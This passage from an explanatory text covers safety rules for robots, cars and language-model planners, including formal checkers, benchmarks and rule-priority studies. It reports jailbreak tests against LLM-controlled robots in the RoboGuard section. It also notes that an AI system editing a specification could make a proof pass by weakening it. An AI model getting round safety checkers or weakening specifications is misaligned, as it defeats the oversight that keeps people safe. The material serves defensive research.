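Collision monitors only prevent actions, but SLEEC@run.time (De Sanctis et al., 2026) can also start them. It enforces the rules for the humanoid robot that guides patients through exercises. One component turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A second evaluates the rules and returns the required action, and a third converts that action into tasks that replace the robot's existing plan.

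In the 750 simulated cases, where the software always gave the expected response, the test program also measured the delay from a change in conditions to the arrival of the instruction:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average total delay | 76.1 ms |
| 99% of total delays | 93 ms or less |
| Longest total delay | 104 ms |
| Average time for evaluating the rules | 1.68 ms |

Most of the delay comes from passing messages and preparing data. In tests by De Sanctis and colleagues on artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set about as large as the biggest published example, with 39 rules, took 15 ms to evaluate.

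A delay of a tenth of a second is negligible when a robot encourages a patient to do another repetition, but it would add a metre to the switching distance of the robot travelling at 10 m/s. The figures also exclude the time needed to recognise conditions with sensors, because the test program supplied the conditions directly, and the time a robot may need to reach a stable point where it can safely change what it is doing. On the humanoid, the researchers demonstrated one rule and had not yet implemented time limits, such as the one-minute rest before the next exercise.

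SLEEC@run.time has no equivalent of the Moral Compass. It evaluates all the rules together, so two of them could require the robot to both open and close the same door. The designers list such incompatible pairs and look for them before the robot goes into service, but the running system has no way to resolve conflicts they miss.

### A fallback that broke the top rule

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the taxi stopped completely, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph before stopping again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

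In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in its recall report that, after some collisions, the software could make a vehicle pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise changed the software to keep the vehicle stationary in such cases.

Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a traffic lane endangers its passengers and other drivers. Here, pulling over gave clearing the lane priority over protecting a person from further injury. An arbitrator that always followed the fallback would have made the same mistake.

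The usual proof of runtime assurance would not have revealed the danger, because it assumes an initial state in which the fallback can still keep the rule. That assumption is false once a car has hit someone, so the proof does not cover what happens next. Nine months before the collision, Brat and Pai recommended verifying that an aircraft's fallback is safe "from any viable system state" once the monitor detects a violation, and for a car those states have to include one with a person trapped underneath.

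Staying still can also be wrong: the taxi should not have moved, but the cart with its wheel on somebody's foot should roll off. A violation score that counts further injury could separate the two cases, but only if the software can locate the person, and outward-facing sensors may not detect someone under the vehicle. The designer therefore needs a default for when the person's position is unknown. One cautious default is to stay still after any collision with a person until somebody has looked under the vehicle. That would have kept the taxi in place, but it would also leave the cart on the worker's foot until a colleague arrived.

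## Controllers that are neural networks or language models

A monitor with a verified fallback can keep a machine safe even if nobody understands its main controller. A verifier may still want to know what that controller will do, which is hard to determine when the decision layer is a neural network. The network's behavior comes from thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusted until the network did well on examples, rather than from rules someone wrote down. No single parameter means "people come before punctuality". Verifiers can prove bounds on a small network's output, but engineers usually leave a large network unverified and prove properties of a separate program that checks its proposals.

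### Bounds on a network's output

A neural-network verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set meets the condition. Suppose a tiny network sets the cart's speed from the reported distance d to the nearest person. It has two neurons, each of which returns zero whenever its sum is negative:

speed = max(0, d − 1) − max(0, d − 1.5)

An engineer wants to prove that the speed stays below 0.6 m/s whenever the reported distance is between 0 and 2 metres. The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron returns at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the speed is at most 1 m/s. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 0.6 m/s limit, because it doesn't take into account that both neurons receive the same distance d.

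The verifier therefore splits the inputs at 1.5 metres. Below that distance, the second neuron returns zero and the speed is at most 0.5 m/s. Above it, both neurons are active and the speed is (d − 1) − (d − 1.5) = 0.5 m/s. This proves the property for every distance in the range, including untested ones.

A network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, so larger networks can be much harder to verify. In 2017, researchers proved properties of this kind for 300-neuron networks that compressed the score table of a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. By 2025, the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these verifiers, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified covered only small changes to given images. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, has nearly 60 times as many parameters. *Safe-SDL*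 (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, still describes neural-network verification as limited for large planning models.

Even a much faster verifier could not prove "never harms a person" in this way, because it needs a set of inputs defined in numbers. "Reported distance between 0 and 2 metres" defines such a set, but nobody can list the pixel values that make up "every camera image that shows a worker". Engineers usually start from one photograph and cover all images that differ slightly from it, which leaves out the same worker seen from behind. The network also outputs only a speed or a sentence, while harm happens later and depends on the brakes, on other people and on how harm is defined. A bound on speed contributes to a safety proof only when a model of the cart's motion shows that the cart can stop in time from that speed.

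### A planner that proposes and a checker that decides

Language models can plan from instructions such as "fetch the red box", so engineers increasingly use them in the decision layer. In a common design, the model proposes a plan and an ordinary program checks it against rules written in temporal logic. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early example for robots. Later systems added models of vehicle motion and rules that adapt to the robot's surroundings.

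*SanDRA* applies the design to driving. The language model receives a written description of the traffic and any command from the passenger. It then ranks its best three from up to 12 combinations of four speed actions and three lane actions. The program translates each one into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, becomes ◇□(standing still), meaning the car eventually comes to rest and stays there. The program then adds formalised traffic rules and calculates every state the car could reach while obeying the whole formula and avoiding other vehicles. An action fails if no such state remains at some point in the planning period. The car takes the first action that passes, or follows a fail-safe trajectory if none does.

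In one test, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the passenger's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranked three options:

1. accelerate and move to the right lane
2. keep the same speed and move to the right lane
3. slow down and stay in lane

The first two failed because they led to a collision. The third avoided a collision under every movement the checker considered for the other vehicles, but it failed once the traffic rules were included. The car was too close to the vehicle ahead to regain a legal distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. Because all three failed, the car braked to a standstill.

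The passenger's command could change the order of the candidate actions but not the test each had to pass, so safety ranked strictly above the request. The traffic rules are not ranked against each other. When the distance rule and the braking rule conflicted, every action failed the test and the fail-safe took over. The braking rule allows this because its exception clause counts a fail-safe manoeuvre as a good reason to brake abruptly.

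The researchers compared four versions with DiLu, a language-model driver that has no formal check, in 90 simulated motorway runs each. These totals and averages combine their three traffic settings:

| Version | Runs with a crash | Steps out of 30 with no crash and no broken rule | Steps using the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | 10.0 | – |
| Most likely movements, no traffic rules | 18 | 12.4 | 7% |
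| Most likely movements, with traffic rules | 1 | 20.1 | 25% |
| All permitted movements, no traffic rules | 0 | 14.6 | 6% |
| All permitted movements, with traffic rules | 0 | 20.6 | 26% |

The proof covers only the movements of other vehicles that the checker includes. When the checker included only the most likely behavior of other drivers, it passed actions that ended in crashes. Even the best version satisfied all three traffic rules in only about two-thirds of steps, partly because most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

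The language model is also the slowest part. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, while verification took 0.033 seconds. A car at 7.7 m/s travels 43 metres while waiting for GPT-4o's answer. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for that answer. The model therefore contributes a preference among safe actions, and a designer has to decide whether that preference is worth the delay.

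### When a language model also writes the rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, also use a language model to write specific safety rules. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, reads these rules and the robot's current map, then writes specific rules in temporal logic, such as □¬goto(region 3) while a person is in region 3.

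A control program combines the specific rules into one requirement that all of them hold, then tests the proposed plan against it. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the program returns the safety specification instead. This creates two ranks, with safety above the user's plan. The safety rules are not ranked against each other, so a robot might be unable to satisfy them all if its only way out of a hazardous area were through a private room. Ravichandran and colleagues simplified an earlier method that handles many ranked specifications, so a designer could restore the additional ranks.

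The control program is proven to always return output that satisfies the safety specification, whatever plan the first model proposes. The proof does not cover the step in which the second model writes that specification.

The test of the whole system used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It covered seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Ten phrasings of each task in three simulated environments gave 210 trials per attack.

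| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak adapted with access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 jailbreak attempts, all of which succeeded without it. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

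The rules also depend on the map. In one demonstration, the robot started with an empty map and an instruction to find and collide with a person. RoboGuard allowed it to explore, and wrote a rule against approaching the person only after the map included one. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written that rule, though the theorem would still have held.

For speeds and forces, a checker can correct a command instead of rejecting it. *Safe-SDL* proposes choosing, from the controls that satisfy a barrier condition, the control u that minimises ‖u − u<sub>AI</sub>‖², where u<sub>AI</sub> is the model's command. Under the barrier function used earlier for the cart, a cart 3 metres from a person may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the language model commands 1.5 m/s, the checker sends 1 m/s. Safety again has strict priority over the model's command, which affects only the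 choice among safe controls.

### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has also tried robot constitutions, which are lists of rules written in ordinary language instead of formal logic. Engineers put them at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such lists automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. One model proposed dangerous changes to everyday photographs, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and a separate image generator made the edits. The first model then wrote rules to prevent the danger. Another process looked for situations in which a rule gave a bad result, then amended the rule. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the process added an exception about minimising harm.

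These constitutions express priorities much more loosely than a rulebook does. One begins with "I should always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans", and its seventh rule is that the robot should follow instructions carefully. For each request, the model has to work out which rule wins from words such as "always prioritize", because the numbering does not define a lexicographic order. *SanDRA* gives a reason for caution, because adding three traffic rules to its prompt made safe proposals only slightly more common. Its designers therefore kept the rules in the checker.

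Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well models judge instructions. Models decide whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation or, if there is a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match labels chosen by human vote. The best score was 84.3%, and automatically amending one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

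The score is a simple percentage, so it does not distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. If half the instructions are undesirable, a model that scores 84.3% might approve almost a third of them, or it might approve none of them and refuse almost a third of the acceptable ones.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers injuries, physical limits and video. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, had five people label each injury scenario and video, and tested models available in September 2025:

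| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point to objects without breaking the robot's stated limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |
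| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Models did well at recognising danger in text but much worse at applying a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" to a picture. Jindal and colleagues removed items on which the raters disagreed, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many situations where people would argue about which rule should come first.

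Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following physical limits and noticing people nearby. The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model while it directs a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger stops for faults or nearby people, avoid tasks the robot cannot do, and ask for help when instructions are unclear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that benchmarks of timely safety responses, including the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, do not yet measure the full delay on a real robot.

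Google DeepMind does not treat these scores as guarantees. The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a separate low-level system for avoiding collisions. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are not for uses that require safety guarantees.

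A benchmark score averages results over a fixed list of questions, but a working robot makes a sequence of decisions, and small error rates add up over that sequence. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that a single action can immediately change the risks around the robot.

Recent robot tests show that capable controllers can still be unsafe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks simulated runs against temporal-logic rules. Learned controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. *LEASH* (2026) tested frontier models controlling robot arms, but excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials.

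### What cheap proofs leave open

Proofs about software used to take a lot of labor. In 2009, a team finished proving that seL4, an operating system kernel, met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and language models automate some of the proofs about moving vehicles. Many people conclude that the main remaining difficulty is writing the right specification.

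RoboGuard supports part of this conclusion. Its designers tested versions in which the second language model wrote the rules without reasoning step by step, or with more randomness in its output:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.3% |
| More randomness | 4.3% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% |
| No step-by-step reasoning, more randomness | 25.7% |

The theorem about the control program applies equally to all four. A better proof would not have prevented the failures, which Ravichandran and colleagues attribute to missing or wrong specifications, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

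Other difficulties remain besides specification. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, *SanDRA* needs sound limits on what other drivers will do, and no one can yet state, let alone prove, a useful safety property of a large language model's whole behaviour. Even if proofs become easier to produce, engineers will still have to measure how brakes and cameras perform.

A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. A small, trusted program checks every step, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The reader still has to check the theorem's statement. If its assumptions contradict each other, as "the gap is at least 3 metres" and "the gap is below 2 metres" do, every conclusion follows and the checker accepts the proof. An AI system allowed to edit the specification could also make a proof succeed by weakening the specification,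 so engineers should lock the statement before asking for a proof.

A short C program in *Formal Raising* shows how code can follow a precise statement of the rules and still choose badly. The program compares actions by the rules they break. Protection of life has the highest priority number, 100. Non-discrimination has 80, but it is also marked as "hard", and the program checks hard rules before priority numbers. Suppose one rescue plan uses a discriminatory criterion but endangers nobody, and another avoids discrimination but endangers someone's life. The program chooses the second. *Formal Raising* presents its ranking only as an illustration, and its own example of a hard rule compares discrimination with a "minor inconvenience", where the result seems reasonable.

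The program also records danger to life as true or false, so endangering five people counts the same as endangering one. If one plan endangers one person and discloses private information, and an otherwise identical plan endangers five people but keeps the information private, the program prefers the second. A proof that the code follows its declared rules would succeed in both cases.

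## Testing whether the rules say what people meant

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described a smart home that would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night. Its software judged actions by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The software applied the principle correctly, but the evacuation failed because the designers had assigned a small penalty to electric light.

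### The smart home that would not evacuate

The software could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A causal model connected these actions to their consequences:

- the lights are on if the software turns them on
- people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight
- people leave the house if the software attempts an evacuation and they can see
- people are safe if they leave the house or if there is no danger in it

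A fire makes the house dangerous. People's safety has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because lighting uses resources.

The principle permits an action only if it passes five tests:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

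During a fire at night, every option fails:

| Option | Result | Total utility | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | Total is not positive |
| Lights only | People can see but stay | −1 | Total is not positive |
| Evacuation only | People cannot see, so they stay | 0 | Total is not positive |
| Both | People leave and are safe | 9 | A bad consequence is intended, and it is the means to a good one |

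The software uses the but-for test, which some definitions of harm also use, to decide what counts as a means. Without the light, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The light is therefore a means to their safety, and its utility is negative. Any negative utility, such as -0.001, would block the evacuation, even if safety were worth a million points. The option also fails the second test, because the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on.

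In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues designed the software, called Juno, to do nothing when it finds no permissible action. They could not agree on how to repair the fire example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the cost to the electricity consumed, as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost is then no longer a means to people's safety, because they could still see if the lights somehow used no electricity. It is also not an intended consequence, and the total is still 9.

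That repair does not fully fix the simplified model printed in the 2024 paper, which lists leaving the house as the intended consequence of an evacuation but gives leaving no utility. If a missing utility counts as zero, no intended consequence is good, and the house would not evacuate in daylight either. Listing safety as the intended consequence solves this. Dennis's 2023 slides give leaving the house a utility of −1, which would also block a daytime evacuation because leaving, the means to safety, would count as bad.

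### Correct reasoning and correct rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish between properties that test the reasoning and properties that test the rules. The proofs about the aircraft and the Asimov governor mostly test the reasoning, by showing that the software picks the option it ranks as least bad. The smart home would pass this kind of test, because it never does anything its theory forbids. To test the rules, somebody has to describe a situation, decide what should happen in it, and check whether the software does that.

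Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that explicit rules still need the second check, which some designers consider unnecessary because the people affected can read and approve the rules. Every line of the smart home's model looks reasonable, but the researchers who wrote it missed the consequence because they had not fully understood the test about means.

Experiments also give reasons to doubt that people can reliably approve rules by reading them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average, they answered 45% correctly. They also tended to approve whatever they were shown, so they did worse on invalid specifications, which a sign-off is supposed to catch, than on valid ones. People might do better with rules in plain English. *Little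 Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread temporal logic, points out that nothing protects a user who misunderstands a property, because the tool applies it as written.

A scenario property states what must happen in a given kind of situation, whatever else is true. For the smart home, it might be "always evacuate in a fire", which Dennis and colleagues wrote as

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

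B marks a belief, and D(evacuate) means the software has attempted an evacuation. They proved this property for two other versions of the home, one that adds up utilities and one based on Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. The model checker covered every sequence of changes between contexts such as day, night and fire.

A scenario property covers only one kind of case, and the two versions still behave differently in others. If noisy children disturb a parent who wants to watch television, the utilitarian home turns on the games console to quiet them. The Kantian home does not, because that would use the children for a purpose that does not benefit them.

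The fire property is also weaker than it sounds. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the house's software could wait an hour before attempting an evacuation and still satisfy the property. It could also attempt an evacuation in the dark and get no one out, because the formula requires only an attempt. A stricter property would require the software to attempt an evacuation within a minute and while people can see.

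Scenario properties are especially useful when rules change after the product is sold. A homeowner might adjust the utilities to save energy without realising that this changes how the system responds to a fire. Dennis and Fisher suggest that software that learns its users' values could re-verify itself against standard scenarios and report any conflict. If the check fails, the user can see from the counterexample a situation where the new settings go wrong. However, the check covers only the scenarios someone thought to include.

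### Asking drivers to compare trajectories

Few driving decisions have an obvious right answer, so researchers ask many people. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 annotators pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same traffic scene in two different ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Each annotator had driven over 20,000 miles in North America. They compared 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes, and each pair received about 24 answers.

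The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to combine the answers. It scores each trajectory so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to pick the higher-scoring trajectory. In every pair, the trajectory with the higher score counts as the group's choice.

Chang and colleagues used these data to test their grouped rulebook, leaving out the rules on progress and comfort. The rulebook ranked the group's choice higher in 80.9% of pairs. By comparison, the median annotator agreed with the group in 84.1% of the pairs they judged. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the annotators' answers, reached 82.3%.

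Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's 19% disagreement to differences between people. That is plausible for close calls, but 84% is not a ceiling. The group's choice is one fixed answer per pair, and a rulebook could in principle match all of them. A better test is whether the errors fall on pairs that divided the annotators. Helou and colleagues published this breakdown for an earlier rulebook, which used a small decision tree for pairs it could not rank:

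| Annotators who chose the more popular trajectory | Pairs | Rulebook's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60% to 70% | 146 | 66.2% |
| 70% to 80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80% to 90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

Among pairs on which more than 90% of annotators agreed, the rulebook still got about one in eight wrong. These mistakes make up roughly a quarter of all its errors, and disagreement among annotators cannot explain them.

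The individual disagreements were more informative than the averages. In one pair of trajectories, the car either drove slightly on the wrong side of the road or passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook put staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so the close pass ranked higher, but all 14 annotators chose the other trajectory. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher-priority rule when they are smaller than a threshold learned from data. Other disagreements revealed a missing rule about giving way at crosswalks.

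### Changing the order or the wording

People's priorities seem to depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules on top and searched for the best order of the other four groups in each of the 92 scenes. Agreement rose to 85.1% when the search could swap only neighbouring groups, and to 86.0% when it could swap any two.

Part of this gain may be an artefact. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scene has only about 18 pairs on average. The default order is one of the 24, so the best order for a scene always scores at least as well as the default on the pairs used to pick it. Chang and colleagues describe a test on held-out data for their tuning of the rules' thresholds, which raised agreement to 81.8%, but none for the scene-specific orders.

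In one of these scenes, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook makes the car change lanes to gain clearance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians, not the car, were closing the gap. The search then ranked predictable behaviour above clearance. This order matches the annotators' preference in this scene, but it would also allow a car to drive up to pedestrians who are standing still. Chang and colleagues note that separating the two cases by who caused the breach could prevent this error. That would be a better fix than changing the order, because the annotators apparently objected to how the clearance rule assigns blame, not to its rank.

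The wording of a rule can matter as much as its position. Chang and colleagues changed one definition at a time and counted how many of the 1,682 verdicts changed:

| Change | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.97% |
| Add up all breaches of vehicle clearance instead of taking the worst | 6 | 1 | 80.92% |
| Decide which vehicles are in front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.63% |
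| Require only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road | 69 | 171 | 78.95% |

The last change reversed about 4% of the verdicts, although most readers would describe both versions as "drive on the correct side". The change to headings altered few verdicts, but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 pairs. An accident investigator who asked why one trajectory ranked above the other would therefore get a different explanation in about 15% of pairs.

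All these results come from a narrow set of scenes with sunny weather and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. Other road users in these scenes do not react to the car. Helou and colleagues also report that the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

### Falsification

Preference data test the rules on recorded trajectories. Falsification tests a controller by searching simulations for a run that breaks the rules. Chang and colleagues used it in four steps:

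1. Describe a traffic scene in Scenic, a programming language for such scenes, and leave some values as ranges. For example, another car's speed might be anywhere from 7 to 10 m/s.
2. Pick a value from each range and simulate the scene with the controller driving.
3. Score the run against the rulebook.
4. Use the score to choose the next values, and repeat.

The search program has to balance returning to values that produced bad runs against trying new ones. It ran 30 simulations per scene, at about 20 seconds each. The scenes included 200 of common traffic and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. Testing one controller on all 227 scenes takes about 38 hours if the simulations run one after another.

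Chang and colleagues tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning and a rule-based planner that follows a given path. They counted a run as a counterexample if it broke at least one rule, whatever that rule's priority. The error value is the sum of the broken rules' priority weights, and ranges from 0 if no rules are broken to 1 if all of them are.

| Scenes | Counterexamples, rule-based | Counterexamples, trained | Average error value, rule-based | Average error value, trained |
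|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

A counterexample rate of 97% can include runs whose only fault was a jerky ride. The search also looks for bad runs on purpose, so the rate does not estimate how often the controller would break a rule on the road. Controllers with similar rates can still have different error values. In near-accidents between vehicles, both controllers broke a rule in almost every run, but the rule-based planner's average error value was nearly twice as high.

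A counterexample in this sense does not show that the controller got its priorities wrong. In one scene, the car drives straight across a junction while an oncoming car turns left in front of it. In one run, it fails to give way and crashes. In another, it swerves and avoids the crash, but ends up off the drivable area and on the wrong side of the road. Both runs are counterexamples, but the rulebook may have required the swerve. Finding out requires searching for a better trajectory, as Xiao and colleagues did for finished drives.

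Someone has to review the runs that falsification finds, because a violation may come from a faulty controller, an unrealistic simulator, or a rule that forbids something sensible. In the last case, the run is a useful scenario to show the people who wrote the rule. A search that finds no violations proves little, because 30 samples cannot cover a continuous range of speeds and distances.

A newer benchmark, *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), has automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and scenes designed to give the controller a reason to break one particular rule. In some, for example, the shortest route runs down a prohibited road. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. They had no explicit access to the traffic rules, which makes these low rates less surprising. One of them improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after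 further training on trajectories that obeyed the signs. It still broke the rule in 3.4% of runs, and in 24.7% it obeyed the rule but did not reach the destination. The benchmark does not systematically test several rules at once, so it cannot show whether a planner prioritizes them correctly.

### Whether the majority is right

A priority order can match the majority's preferences and still be wrong. If nine drivers in ten like a car that passes close to pedestrians, the pedestrians still have reason to object. Only experienced drivers could take part in the Reasonable Crowd study, which left out children and most blind people, yet the participants' answers led Helou and colleagues to suggest that the rule on distance from pedestrians beside the road might be too strict. Dennis and colleagues ask in their ethics statement who is excluded when designers consult people about values.

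People's preferences may also differ from the principles they endorse. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a simulated car on people's choices between trajectories in unavoidable collisions. A written rule required the car to minimise casualties. The trained car followed that rule in only 42.5% of test scenarios, largely because the raters had favoured sacrificing the car's own occupants. Mbrice and colleagues interpret this as a gap between people's stated ethics and the ethics they live by. The study had only two raters, both from a college population, so it shows that such a gap can arise but provides almost no evidence about the public.

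Another weakness of an agreement score is that it counts every pair equally. In one pair from the 2021 data, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest ranked the collision with the pedestrian as better, even though it had the highest overall agreement of all the models. The rulebook's top rule prevents that mistake. Some evaluations also drop the contested cases. *DriveJudge* (2026) scores driving metrics by how often they match human preferences, but first removes pairs with no clear preference, where a priority order is most likely to be in dispute.

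Helou and colleagues reply that there is no widely accepted definition of reasonable driving, so data are important for capturing what society wants. They use the annotators' answers to look for flaws in their rulebook, which they do not present as the correct one. Chang and colleagues limit the majority's power in another way, by fixing the safety-critical rules at the top and letting preferences reorder only the rules below them. Meeting people's expectations may itself improve safety, since a pedestrian can more easily avoid a car that behaves predictably.

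These replies justify using preferences to find mistakes, but not treating the agreement score as a target. Once a designer has tuned the priority order to raise the score, the same data can no longer serve as an independent check. A two-point gain could also come from pleasing drivers at the expense of people who were never asked.

### When the scenarios and the rules disagree

A practitioner whose rules fail a scenario can change the rules, change the model behind them, or decide that the expected answer was wrong. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. When a principle and a judgement conflict, it helps to ask which one people are more sure of. For example, people would sooner reject a theory about means and ends than the judgement that a burning house should be evacuated.

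Several repairs remain, and each has side effects. Moving the negative utility from the light to the electricity works, but the same move could permit actions that the principle is meant to forbid. Suppose someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The man's body stops the trolley, and the impact kills him. If the modeller assigns the negative utility to his death instead of the impact, the death is not a means to anything, and the push passes all five tests. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

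Dropping the test about means would not be enough, because the light would still be a bad intended consequence. The designers would also have to drop the test against bad intended consequences, and the software could then deliberately harm one person to bring a greater benefit to others. The easiest repair to verify is a separate rule, "in a fire, evacuate", that overrides the principle, but it would send people down a burning staircase unless somebody added an exception.

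After any repair, the practitioner should therefore rerun every scenario, including those where the software ought to refuse. The practitioner should also hide some scenarios from the people rewriting the rules, because rules patched after each failure will pass the scenarios they were patched for but may fail the next one. When a majority opposes a rule that protects people who had no say in the preference data, that is a reason to consult those people before changing the rule. Juno's designers could not agree on a repair, and a company selling such a house would have to name someone with the authority to choose one.
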